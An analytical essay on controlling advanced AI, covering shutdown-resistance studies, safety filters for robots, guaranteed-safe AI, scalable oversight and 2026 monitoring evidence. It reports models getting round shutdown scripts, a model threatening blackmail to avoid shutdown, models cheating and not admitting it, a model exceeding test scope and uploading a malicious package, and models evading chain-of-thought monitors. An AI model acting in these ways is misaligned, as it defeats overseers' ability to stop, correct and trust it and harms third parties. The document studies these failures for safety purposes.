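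Nayebi also proves that obedience does not by itself make an agent beneficial. To guarantee benefit, he assumes that people switch the agent off whenever its action looks harmful, and that switching it off is harmless on average. The second assumption is doubtful for a robot surgeon halfway through an operation. He lists robotic control, with its continuous range of movements, among the settings that still need work. If an attacker rewrites the agent, no general test can determine whether the altered version will ever disobey, because such a test would solve the halting problem.

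### Whether current models stop when told to

Current training methods do not produce any of these machines. Developers largely reward language models for answers that people approve of and for finishing tasks. As Nayebi points out, such methods merge obedience, honesty and usefulness into one learned score, and nothing guarantees that obedience takes priority when they conflict. Models usually stop when told to, but researchers have to establish that by testing.

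Thorstad recounts a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, then threatened to expose the affair. He also describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the script in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Much of it therefore looks like confusion about which instruction took priority, though such confusion is still a problem for anyone trying to shut a machine down.

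*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, inserted stop requests into recorded coding work and gave seven models a way to check each request's digital signature. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of software tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. The worst result was 11.7 percent, from Qwen 3.8 27B. In most failures on the two sets of tasks, the model kept working without openly refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed those failures.

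The signature check greatly reduced failures. Without it, Qwen's failure rate on the harder set of tasks was 47.5 percent, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23 percent. This resembles the off-switch game with an unreliable signal, since a model that cannot tell who sent an order has some reason to ignore it. But a model that obeys every order can be stopped by a fake one. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop orders in files the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none.

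Doubt about the sender cannot explain all the failures, because about 61 percent of those in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that they were putting the task first, much as the coffee robot does. When one order to stop cited a nearly exhausted budget, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In another trial it verified a shutdown order and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it.

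## Proven safety limits for robots

A robot that ignores a stop request is less dangerous if its controller cannot move the motors directly. Engineers can put a simpler device between the controller and the motors and prove that it passes on only commands that keep the robot within set bounds. The proof covers the device and the robot's mechanics and does not require predicting the controller's commands, so the controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. For the same reason, the theorem that no program can determine for every program whether it will cause harm does not apply.

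### How a safety filter works

Control engineers call such a device a safety filter. The most popular kind uses a control barrier function, and Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory. Let *x* be the robot's state, such as its position and speed, and *u* the command sent to its motors. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter's job is to stop *h* from falling below zero, and it does so by enforcing a limit on how fast *h* may fall:

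d*h*/d*t* ≥ -α(*h*)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets *h* fall quickly far from danger, only slowly close to danger, and not at all at zero. The function *h* qualifies as a barrier function if, in every state, the motors can carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition. The filter runs many times a second and finds the permitted command closest to the one the controller requested, so a request that already satisfies the condition goes through unchanged. Ames and colleagues show that, under some smoothness conditions, a robot that starts in a safe state stays in safe states, and that the filter steers it back if noise pushes it out.

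Suppose a robot arm is moving at 1.5 m/s straight towards a stationary person. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². It travels 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m before the brakes act and 1.5² / (2 × 3) = 0.375 m while braking, so it needs 0.525 m to stop. When the person is that close, the filter has to override any command to keep going.

A barrier function makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. Let *h* be the distance to the person minus the stopping distance, which is *d* - 0.1*v* - *v*²/6 for an arm at distance *d* and speed *v*. If α(*h*) = 2*h*, the condition becomes a ceiling on the arm's acceleration, (2*h* - *v*) / (0.1 + *v*/3). At 1.5 m/s it gives these limits:

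| Distance to the person | *h* | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.475 | speeding up by at most 2.4 m/s² |
| 1.275 m | 0.75 | holding speed, but not speeding up |
| 1 m | 0.475 | only braking at 0.9 m/s² or harder |
| 0.525 m | 0 | only braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |

While the arm is in a safe state, the filter never demands more than the 3 m/s² that the brakes can deliver. (The formula treats the delay simply as extra distance, whereas a full proof would include it in the equations of motion.)

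### What the proof rests on

The proof applies to a real arm only if the equations describe that arm accurately. If wear has reduced the braking to 2 m/s², an arm that begins an emergency stop 0.525 m from a person is still moving at about 0.87 m/s when it reaches them. With the original braking but a delay of 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, it reaches them at about 0.95 m/s. If the sensor misses somebody behind a pallet, the filter receives no distance to that person and lets the arm continue.

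The person may also move. Someone walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 m in the 0.6 seconds the arm takes to stop, so the filter needs a gap of 1.485 m. Engineers can assume this worst case instead of predicting where people will walk, but doing so adds nearly a metre to the gap.

The arm's filter also equates harm with contact. It would not stop the arm from dropping a load on someone or blocking a fire exit. A care robot has to touch a patient to lift them, so its designers would need a different formula, perhaps a limit on force.

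Engineers deal with ordinary faults by adding safety margins and backup parts. If two sensors each miss one person in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both miss the same person only once in a million. But a capable controller might bring about those failures deliberately. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, warned that a system with a motive to break its constraints would look for states in which the model is wrong. For example, a controller might learn that the camera loses people against a bright window and approach from that side, and the filter would approve every command. Omohundro therefore wanted designers to prove that the constraints hold and also give such systems goals that favour obeying them. This is sensible, but it brings back the problem of getting the goals right, which the filter was supposed to avoid.

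Filters can also make robots worse at their jobs. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that a filter may create resting points that the original controller did not have. For example, an arm reaching for a shelf behind a person might stop in front of them and stay there, even though it could have gone round. A better choice of barrier function or controller can make this less likely. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) adds that valid barrier functions are hard to find when motors have limited power, and that industrial firms often avoid filters because a filter might disturb a well-tuned controller during normal work. Its own filter provably does not interfere with the controller within a normal operating region, which may make firms more willing to install one.

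### From robot arms to guaranteed-safe AI

In *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), Steve Omohundro described a Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy, in which people would first build limited AI systems with proofs of safety, then use them to design and verify more powerful ones. The early systems would provably run only on specified hardware, use only the resources allotted to them, shut down under specified conditions, and limit their self-improvement so that these constraints survived. These are all properties of computers, and in *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015) Omohundro conceded that safety is harder to specify for systems that act directly in the world. He left that problem for later.

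*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extended the idea to drones, robots, DNA synthesisers and chip factories. Secure hardware would block each device from acting without a proof that the action met a formal specification. An AI could write both the software and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. This division of labour is attractive because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The paper mentions a checker only 300 lines long. If the checker is correct, no AI, however intelligent, can get a false theorem past it.

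They also argue that proof is the only way people can be sure of controlling AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property with no proof can be violated in some way, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. But a property may have a proof that nobody has found, or one too long to write down, so the lack of a known proof does not show that the property can be violated. The theorem also concerns mathematical structures that satisfy the axioms exactly, while a physical part such as a gearbox satisfies them only approximately.

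*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes this uncertainty in its framework. It describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the model. For the robot arm, these are the equations of motion, the requirement that *h* stay at or above zero, and the barrier-function proof. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. The paper also recommends watching for signs that the world model is wrong and, if they appear, switching to a trustworthy backup controller, since a moving car cannot safely be left without a controller.

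Errors in the model behind a safety proof add up over time. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 - ε)^*n*. For a safety filter that runs ten times a second, with ε at one in a million, that guaranteed probability is about 96 percent for an hour but only 75 percent for an eight-hour shift. Most errors would injure nobody, so the real risk of injury may be much lower, but engineers would need other evidence to show it.

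### What engineers have proved so far

The clearest successes have been in software. In HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The proofs covered only the software, not the flight. This distinction is central to Andrew Dickson's criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proofs covered the program's internal design, but not the landing or the possibility of a transistor failing during the descent. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. He concludes that people will not get strong guarantees about AI in the physical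 world, and at best will get guarantees about rough approximations of that world over short periods.

Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that guaranteed-safe AI does not require a failure rate of zero, since the specification can allow for probabilities. That answers part of the criticism, but a probability calculated from a model is only as accurate as the model. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, said that the three-part scheme moves the problem without solving it, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time directly working out what could go wrong.

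Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. This is a good defence for the robot arm, because a factory inspector can measure the braking and the delay. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker, because the AI's model might be in a form that no person could audit.

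The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, is backing an attempt to put the idea into practice through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) describes the original plan to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep that agent within agreed limits. ARIA wanted to show by the end of the programme that AI could outperform existing operations in at least one narrow domain while staying within such limits.

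The Safeguarded AI programme has since moved away from physical machines. David Dalrymple, then its director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went towards an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs. ARIA also dropped a second round of funding for systems in which software controls physical processes, though the first-round projects continue. One of those teams has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects sharing £22 million will test whether AI can help prove that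 widely used software and hardware are secure.

Nora Ammann, the new director, wrote in the programme's May 2026 thesis that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers had become less likely. She lists robots in human environments among the possible applications, but the programme is due to end in late 2027. The change of direction leaves the original demonstration for others to attempt. It is weak evidence about whether filters work on robots, because ARIA gave the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks as its reasons and reported no failed trial.

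### Agents that persuade, trade or design machines

The household robot in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* shows how quickly safety becomes hard to specify. It has to clean rooms, fetch things and adapt to a person's needs while "ensuring no harm comes to humans". A filter can enforce a minimum distance, but nobody has a formula for everything a robot could do wrong in a kitchen. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is vague and has disputed edge cases. Engineers can substitute something measurable, but a capable system that plans to meet the substitute may still cause the harm the substitute was meant to prevent. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

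Narrow limits can still usefully constrain an agent that designs machines or molecules. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesisers should make only what has been proven safe. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a sequence safe for humans might require a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and Dickson noted that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. But proving that a synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens requires no model of the human body. An inventive designer could still produce a dangerous sequence that is not on the list. Similarly, a factory could build only robots that have a safety filter, although this would not show that a robot's purpose was harmless.

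Trading falls in between. A filter could cap the size of an agent's orders or the money it may lose in a day, since both are numbers in the agent's own accounts. These caps would protect the agent's owner, but harm to everyone else depends on how other traders respond. Many agents could still sell at once and cause a crash, even if each stayed within its caps.

Safety is hardest to prove when an AI can persuade people. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology conservative enough to support a proof that an AI would not exploit it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for every one of them. For the robot arm, this meant allowing for a person walking towards it, which required less than a metre of extra floor space. But a person who reads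 a message might do almost anything afterwards. A model that includes all of those reactions would force the filter to block every message, and the proof would not cover any reactions the model left out.

A controller that cannot get a forbidden command through the arm's filter might still persuade a technician that the safety margin is too wide. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so they want secure hardware to also enforce the rules for changing a limit, such as requiring a vote. A vote would force the controller to persuade more people, but as long as people can revise the limits, no proof about the robot can guarantee that they won't be talked into a bad revision.

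## Supervising a machine faster and more capable than its supervisors

People need to know what a machine is doing and whether it is going well to set its limits and revise them sensibly. This becomes harder as the machine gets faster and more capable than they are. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion*, published in November 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, that it would be practically impossible with a superintelligence. He expects AI to take power from its users as it becomes more autonomous, whereas a tool gives its users power. In his view, winning a race to superintelligence would decide only who releases it, and the winner would soon lose control of it.

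### Five properties of meaningful control

Aguirre says that people have meaningful control of an AI system only if it has five properties. In the case of an AI that runs a container port, they would mean roughly this:

- **Comprehensibility:** the port's managers can find out what the AI is doing and why.
- **Goal modification:** they can tell it to put medical supplies ahead of more profitable cargo.
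- **Behavioural boundaries:** they can forbid it to swing a load over an occupied walkway.
- **Decision override:** they can cancel its order to turn a ship away.
- **Emergency shutdown:** they can stop every crane at once.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a similar standard for AI agents, called interruptibility. Operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse what an agent does, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. Reversal is the hardest of these for a machine with physical capabilities. The port can restore a deleted customs record from a backup, but it cannot undo dropping a container on a lorry.

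Some of Aguirre's properties require much more understanding than others. A manager can stop the cranes without knowing the day's schedule, and a safety filter can keep loads away from walkways with nobody watching. But people can cancel a bad order only if they recognise that it is bad, and they can improve the AI's goals only if they know what the present goals are leading to. People supervising a superintelligence could therefore have a working off switch but very little idea of when to use it.

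### Aguirre's three arguments

Aguirre argues that trying to control a superintelligence is "a losing proposition regardless of initial constraints". The argument is that control is adversarial by nature, because it sets people against the system they are trying to restrain, and that a superintelligence would be faster, more strategic and more capable than they are.

The word "regardless" is too strong, because greater ability wins a contest only if the rules and starting position allow it. The best chess program will lose to a decent amateur if it starts with only its king, and no intelligence can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. Aguirre's conclusion is more plausible for a system loose in the world, because it has far more possible actions than a chess player and the people who set its constraints may not know them all.

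In his most interesting argument, he assumes that alignment has succeeded perfectly, so the superintelligence wants what people want. Its thinking, he argues, would still be so much faster, deeper and more complex than theirs that the two could not be compared. He concludes that human control would be impossible or meaningless even though nothing was resisting it.

Aguirre compares a human supervising such a machine to a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff live through 400, or ten working weeks. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, explains that the employees mean well but cannot wait that long for every decision, so they work around the executive and gradually shift authority to themselves.

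A company like that isn't perfectly aligned with a boss who wants to be consulted. If people want to keep the final say, a machine that shared all their wishes would slow down and wait for them. They would keep control but lose much of the benefit of the machine's speed. How much of that benefit they would give up for human checking is a question for economists. The argument also assumes that people can control only what they can follow. Chin and colleagues reject a similar assumption, because they hold that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a patient who cannot follow a knee operation still decides whether to have it.

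I think Aguirre nevertheless has a point. The patient can get a second opinion, ask how earlier patients fared and notice whether the knee still hurts. Someone supervising a superintelligence might have no comparable evidence except what the machine supplied. They would be relying on the machine being aligned. If it wasn't, they would need control but have little means of discovering the misalignment.

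The remaining argument is about the setting in which companies develop AI. The companies are racing one another, they save money by delegating to machines, and the systems may spread on their own. Aguirre concludes that these conditions will systematically undermine robust control measures, which is a claim about how people behave.

He concedes that people might reach a controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems, built with extreme care and made more capable only gradually, although this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. *Control Inversion* therefore does not claim that the control problem is unsolvable in principle. It argues that developers are much closer to building superintelligence than to controlling it, which fits the call in his earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), not to build it.

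### Reviewing a year's work every week

A manager who superficially checks one employee's work for an hour a week spends 52 hours a year on it. If a machine does a year of human-equivalent work in a week, an equally superficial check takes about 52 hours every week, so a manager who still has only one hour will cover less than 2 percent of the work.

Hiring more reviewers works for one machine, since two full-time people can handle the 52 hours of reading it requires each week, but for a thousand copies the company would need 1,300 people reading 40 hours a week. Spot checks also help, but they are likely to miss a scheme that involves few harmful actions. If the manager picks actions at random and recognises a harmful one on sight, a scheme that takes 36 harmful actions has about an even chance of being caught, compared with about 2 percent for a scheme that takes only one.

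Adding reviewers does not reduce delay. If a committee takes a day to approve a change of plan, the machine does 52 days' work on the old plan in the meantime. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may be ineffective for agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, especially when many agents interact.

Supervisors regain some of this time when the work is physical. An AI might plan a year of port traffic in an afternoon, but a crane takes just as long to lift a container whoever operates it, and concrete still needs weeks to harden. A fleet of robots gets more done mainly by adding robots. An inspector can therefore walk round a building site at a human pace and see what has been built, but may not be able to tell what it is for.

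People also don't have to approve everything the AI does. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), bounded permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can all reduce the work of supervision. The port's managers might let the AI stack ordinary containers without approval but require a signature before it moves explosives. The paper also points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way of providing essential services afterwards. If the port brings in a city's food, its managers may be able to keep the AI switched off for only a few days before the city runs short.

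### Supervising through weaker AI

The main reply to Aguirre is that people could leave most of the checking to machines. They would use an AI they trust to supervise one a little more capable. Once satisfied with that one, they would use it to supervise the next, and so on up to systems far beyond their own understanding. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably oversee a stronger system. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also lists self-critique, in which a model looks for flaws in its own work, and games in which one system proves claims and another verifies them.

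In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to defeat oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop the Houdini. They rated every model in each role on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

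They expected skill at any one game to stay flat until a model is good enough to play at all, then rise with general ability, then level off once there is nothing left to learn. Models that wrote programs to play a simple counting game followed this pattern. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines to the results of four oversight games and calculated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability:

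| Game | The Guard's task | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find the one secret killer among six players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a flaw hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | keep a fictional company's AI from escaping | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate appears to have by far the best result, but a judge choosing at random would be right half the time. The estimates fall further as the gap widens beyond 400 points, and Debate levels off at about 50 percent. In Backdoor Code, the more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their flaws worked, not because they were better at hiding working flaws.

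These figures already assume the best number of stages for each game. The value of working in stages depends on how a Guard fares against a Houdini of equal general ability. Suppose the Guard has an 800-point advantage in such a match and so wins 99 percent of the time, and that both roles improve equally with general ability. If the final Houdini is 1,200 points more capable than the first Guard, the formula used by Engels and colleagues gives these results:

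| Number of stages | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that every stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% |
| 7 | 97% | 83% |
| 12 | 98% | 81% |

Dividing the gap into seven stages raises the chance of success from 9 to 83 percent. Adding more stages lowers it slightly, because each one is another opportunity to fail. Dividing the gap helps only if the Guard already has an advantage over an equally capable Houdini, because a chain of supervisors can preserve that advantage but can't create it.

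This answers part of Aguirre's argument from conflict, because constraints can stop a more capable opponent from winning, and people can choose tasks and arrangements that favour the Guard. But it is not very reassuring, because Engels and colleagues note that if companies repeat the process for each new generation of AI, and one failure means permanent loss of control, even a small risk each time adds up, as a constant yearly risk of catastrophe does.

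The percentages are rough estimates. Engels and colleagues tested single stages and calculated the results for chains by treating the stages as independent. But if a Guard misses a flaw in its successor, every later stage may depend on an untrustworthy supervisor. The Houdinis were also only playing a role they had been instructed to play, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are now well behind the best. The results will probably still vary by type of task even when these percentages are out of date.

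Later research has mostly looked for better protocols. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes work by Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues on when debate remains reliable even though debaters can make obfuscated arguments, whose errors are too hard to find. The paper's own protocol supervises agents during use and has formal guarantees. It draws on conformal methods, which typically use past cases to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. In their basic form, these methods assume that new cases resemble past ones, which might not be true of a system much more capable than any before it.

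### The evidence of 2026

Developers typically use one AI to monitor another AI agent, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The monitor reads the agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the text in which the agent works out what to do.

People could hardly supervise such a machine alone. After Anthropic learned that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, it searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At ten minutes each, one person would have needed more than 750 years of full-time work to review them.

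In September 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of the four incidents it had found. The instructions for each test said the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic had first thought the models sincerely believed the internet was part of a simulation. It now concluded that they had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away strong evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to hide evidence.

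Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. When the company later ran its monitors on the incidents, those designed to block actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour, but one that also relied on the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A supervisor that relies on a machine's own account can therefore be misled even when the machine isn't trying to deceive it.

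A separate incident shows that a faulty set-up was not the whole problem. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI has also tested models for cheating, which means reaching a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model it tested tried to cheat, and models did not reliably admit it when asked.

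In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were also weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One of these is models' need to reason in writing. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the hardest mathematics problems that earlier models could solve without written working would take a strong student about six minutes, while a recent model solved problems that would take about 40. Monitors have less to read when a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. AISI still considers monitoring useful, and in its tests monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

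So far, the limited abilities of AI models have probably done more than supervision to keep the danger low. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely, partly because the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because of what the models could not do. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was brief and relied on Anthropic's own account. METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*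 (2026), which again judged the risk of catastrophe low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

This is good evidence that supervision in 2026 falls short of Aguirre's five properties, particularly comprehensibility, but much weaker evidence about what is possible in principle. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented its four incidents, and the monitor that Mythos 5 misled was one design among several. The weakening AISI measured occurred under current training methods, which developers could change. The encouraging results are equally limited, because models that are safe because they lack ability cannot show whether supervision would work on a superintelligence.

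The evidence also comes almost entirely from software, where a monitor may have little to examine besides commands and text. A port's supervisors can check the AI's reports by counting the containers on the quay. They would still need to keep the cameras, and the people or machines that review the footage, out of the AI's control.

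## Economic models of a superintelligence that limits what it takes

Some economists have asked what would happen if no filter, off switch or supervisor could restrict a superintelligence and it gave no weight to human welfare. They argue that it might still leave people a good deal, because it would lose more than it gained by taking everything. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also appeal to AI systems' self-interest. They propose giving these systems legal rights, so that they have more to gain from peace than from war.

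The economists' usual example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. It is not hostile to people, but it could use the metal, land and machinery they own.

### An AI with a control problem of its own

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) places a superintelligent AI in a "jungle", a model economy devised by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in which power, not voluntary exchange, determines who gets what. Anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Taking uses up no resources, and the weak cannot band together against the strong.

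According to Gans's Proposition 1, if an AI is stronger than every person and always has a use for more resources, the only stable outcome is that it takes everything. This restates the usual fear. It follows almost directly from the assumptions and does not explain how the AI became so strong.

In Proposition 2 the AI starts with no strength and has to use resources to gain it, for instance by developing weapons. Suppose people fall into ten groups of increasing strength, each owning 10 tonnes of steel. The AI can get the weakest group's steel without using any, perhaps by persuasion, but uses 6 tonnes to overpower each further group. It makes a net gain of 4 tonnes from each of those nine groups and ends up with 46, having taken all 100. If overpowering each of the five strongest groups takes 12 tonnes instead, the AI stops after the five weakest, with 26 tonnes. Gans shows that the AI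 takes everything if each increase in strength brings in more than it uses up, provided the AI already holds enough resources to make each increase.

He then defines the control problem so that it can apply to anyone, human or machine, who switches on an AI. They have a control problem if three conditions hold:

- the AI's interests differ from theirs;
- the AI wants more than it could take from everyone who is no stronger than they are, so it will want their resources too;
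- the AI is stronger than they are.

A person who switches on a paperclip maximiser may meet all three conditions, and so may a paperclip maximiser that switches on another AI. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. Such an AI would become stronger than the maximiser that created it. It would take the maximiser's steel, use it to become even stronger and make no paperclips.

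In Gans's model, the paperclip maximiser never switches on a power-seeking AI, because that AI would gain power over it (Proposition 3). The maximiser can safely switch on a research AI that finds ways to turn wood into paperclip material, because the research AI gains no power over it. The research AI will not switch on a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason the maximiser will not. Gans concludes that the maximiser would get all its resources through voluntary trade, and that its existence could not make people worse off.

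That last step is hasty, because voluntary trade can hurt people who take no part in it. If the maximiser bought farmland for its factories at prices farmers were glad to accept, other people might no longer be able to afford food.

The rest of the argument depends on the AI having to delegate. Gans leaves open whether an AI could improve itself directly and still keep its original goal. If it can, he accepts that the control problem returns, and the AI behaves as in Proposition 2.

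An AI might also get around the problem without improving itself. It could run copies of itself, which would have no conflict of interest if its goal is for more paperclips to exist, whoever makes them. It could also gain strength by operating drones and robots that have no goals, much as a soldier drives a tank. Physical capabilities therefore make it less plausible that an AI would need a power-seeking partner.

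Even an AI that had to delegate power-seeking to another AI might risk betrayal. Gans considers whether it could program its offspring to hand over whatever they seized and then switch themselves off, but he doubts that this would work because the offspring could never be quite sure that their job was done. Proposition 3 assumes that betrayal is certain, though, and even a small chance of loyalty could justify the risk. If the maximiser could make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips by trading and 100,000 tonnes with all the world's resources, and it valued every paperclip equally, it would do better to switch on the power-seeking AI whenever the chance of loyalty was above 1 percent.

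A similar problem has not deterred people. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement, cited by Salib and Goldstein, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies kept building more capable systems. A lone superintelligence, however, would not face the competition that those companies faced.

If Gans is right, the paperclip maximiser holds back because it does not know how to control a stronger AI that it might create. People did not set that limit and cannot adjust it, so it keeps them safe without giving them control. They might even remove the limit by accident, because a method that let people control a stronger AI might also let the paperclip maximiser control one.

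### Stealing, skimming and taxing

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) considers a harder case, in which the AI is strong enough to control any other AI it creates. The AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson, an economist, puts the AI in four situations, each worse for people than the one before.

A government can still punish theft. The AI will trade for zinc rather than steal it if it expects punishment, but people will punish it only if that costs them less than tolerating the theft. If a theft costs them £5 million and punishing it would cost £20 million, they will not punish it, and an AI that foresees this will steal. Thompson points out that societies tolerate some human crime for the same reason. An AI could exploit this tolerance by stealing small amounts often. People might then punish a theft even at a loss to discourage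 the next one, but Thompson's single-round game leaves this out.

Thompson next considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has rivals. Several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move their zinc production between territories. If the local AI takes everything, people leave for good. It may therefore prefer to skim, taking little enough that they stay.

In the third situation, people have nowhere to go because one AI rules everywhere or the rivals collude. The AI can either seize everything or tax people lightly enough that it is still worth their while to produce. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' prosperity because he lives off what they produce.

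The AI's choice depends on three quantities:

- *S* is its gain in the period when it seizes everything;
- *s* is its gain in each period after that, when people produce much less;
- *T* is its gain in each period if it taxes instead.

It also depends on the AI's discount factor δ, which is higher the more patient the AI is. Taxing forever is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 - δ). Seizing everything is worth *S* now and *s* in every later period, or *S* + δ*s*/(1 - δ) in total. The AI therefore taxes if

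*T*/(1 - δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 - δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 - δ gives *T* ≥ *S* - δ*S* + δ*s*, which rearranges to

δ(*S* - *s*) ≥ *S* - *T*

The right side is the extra amount the AI would get now by seizing everything. The left side is the fall in its income afterwards, discounted because it comes later. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals skims.

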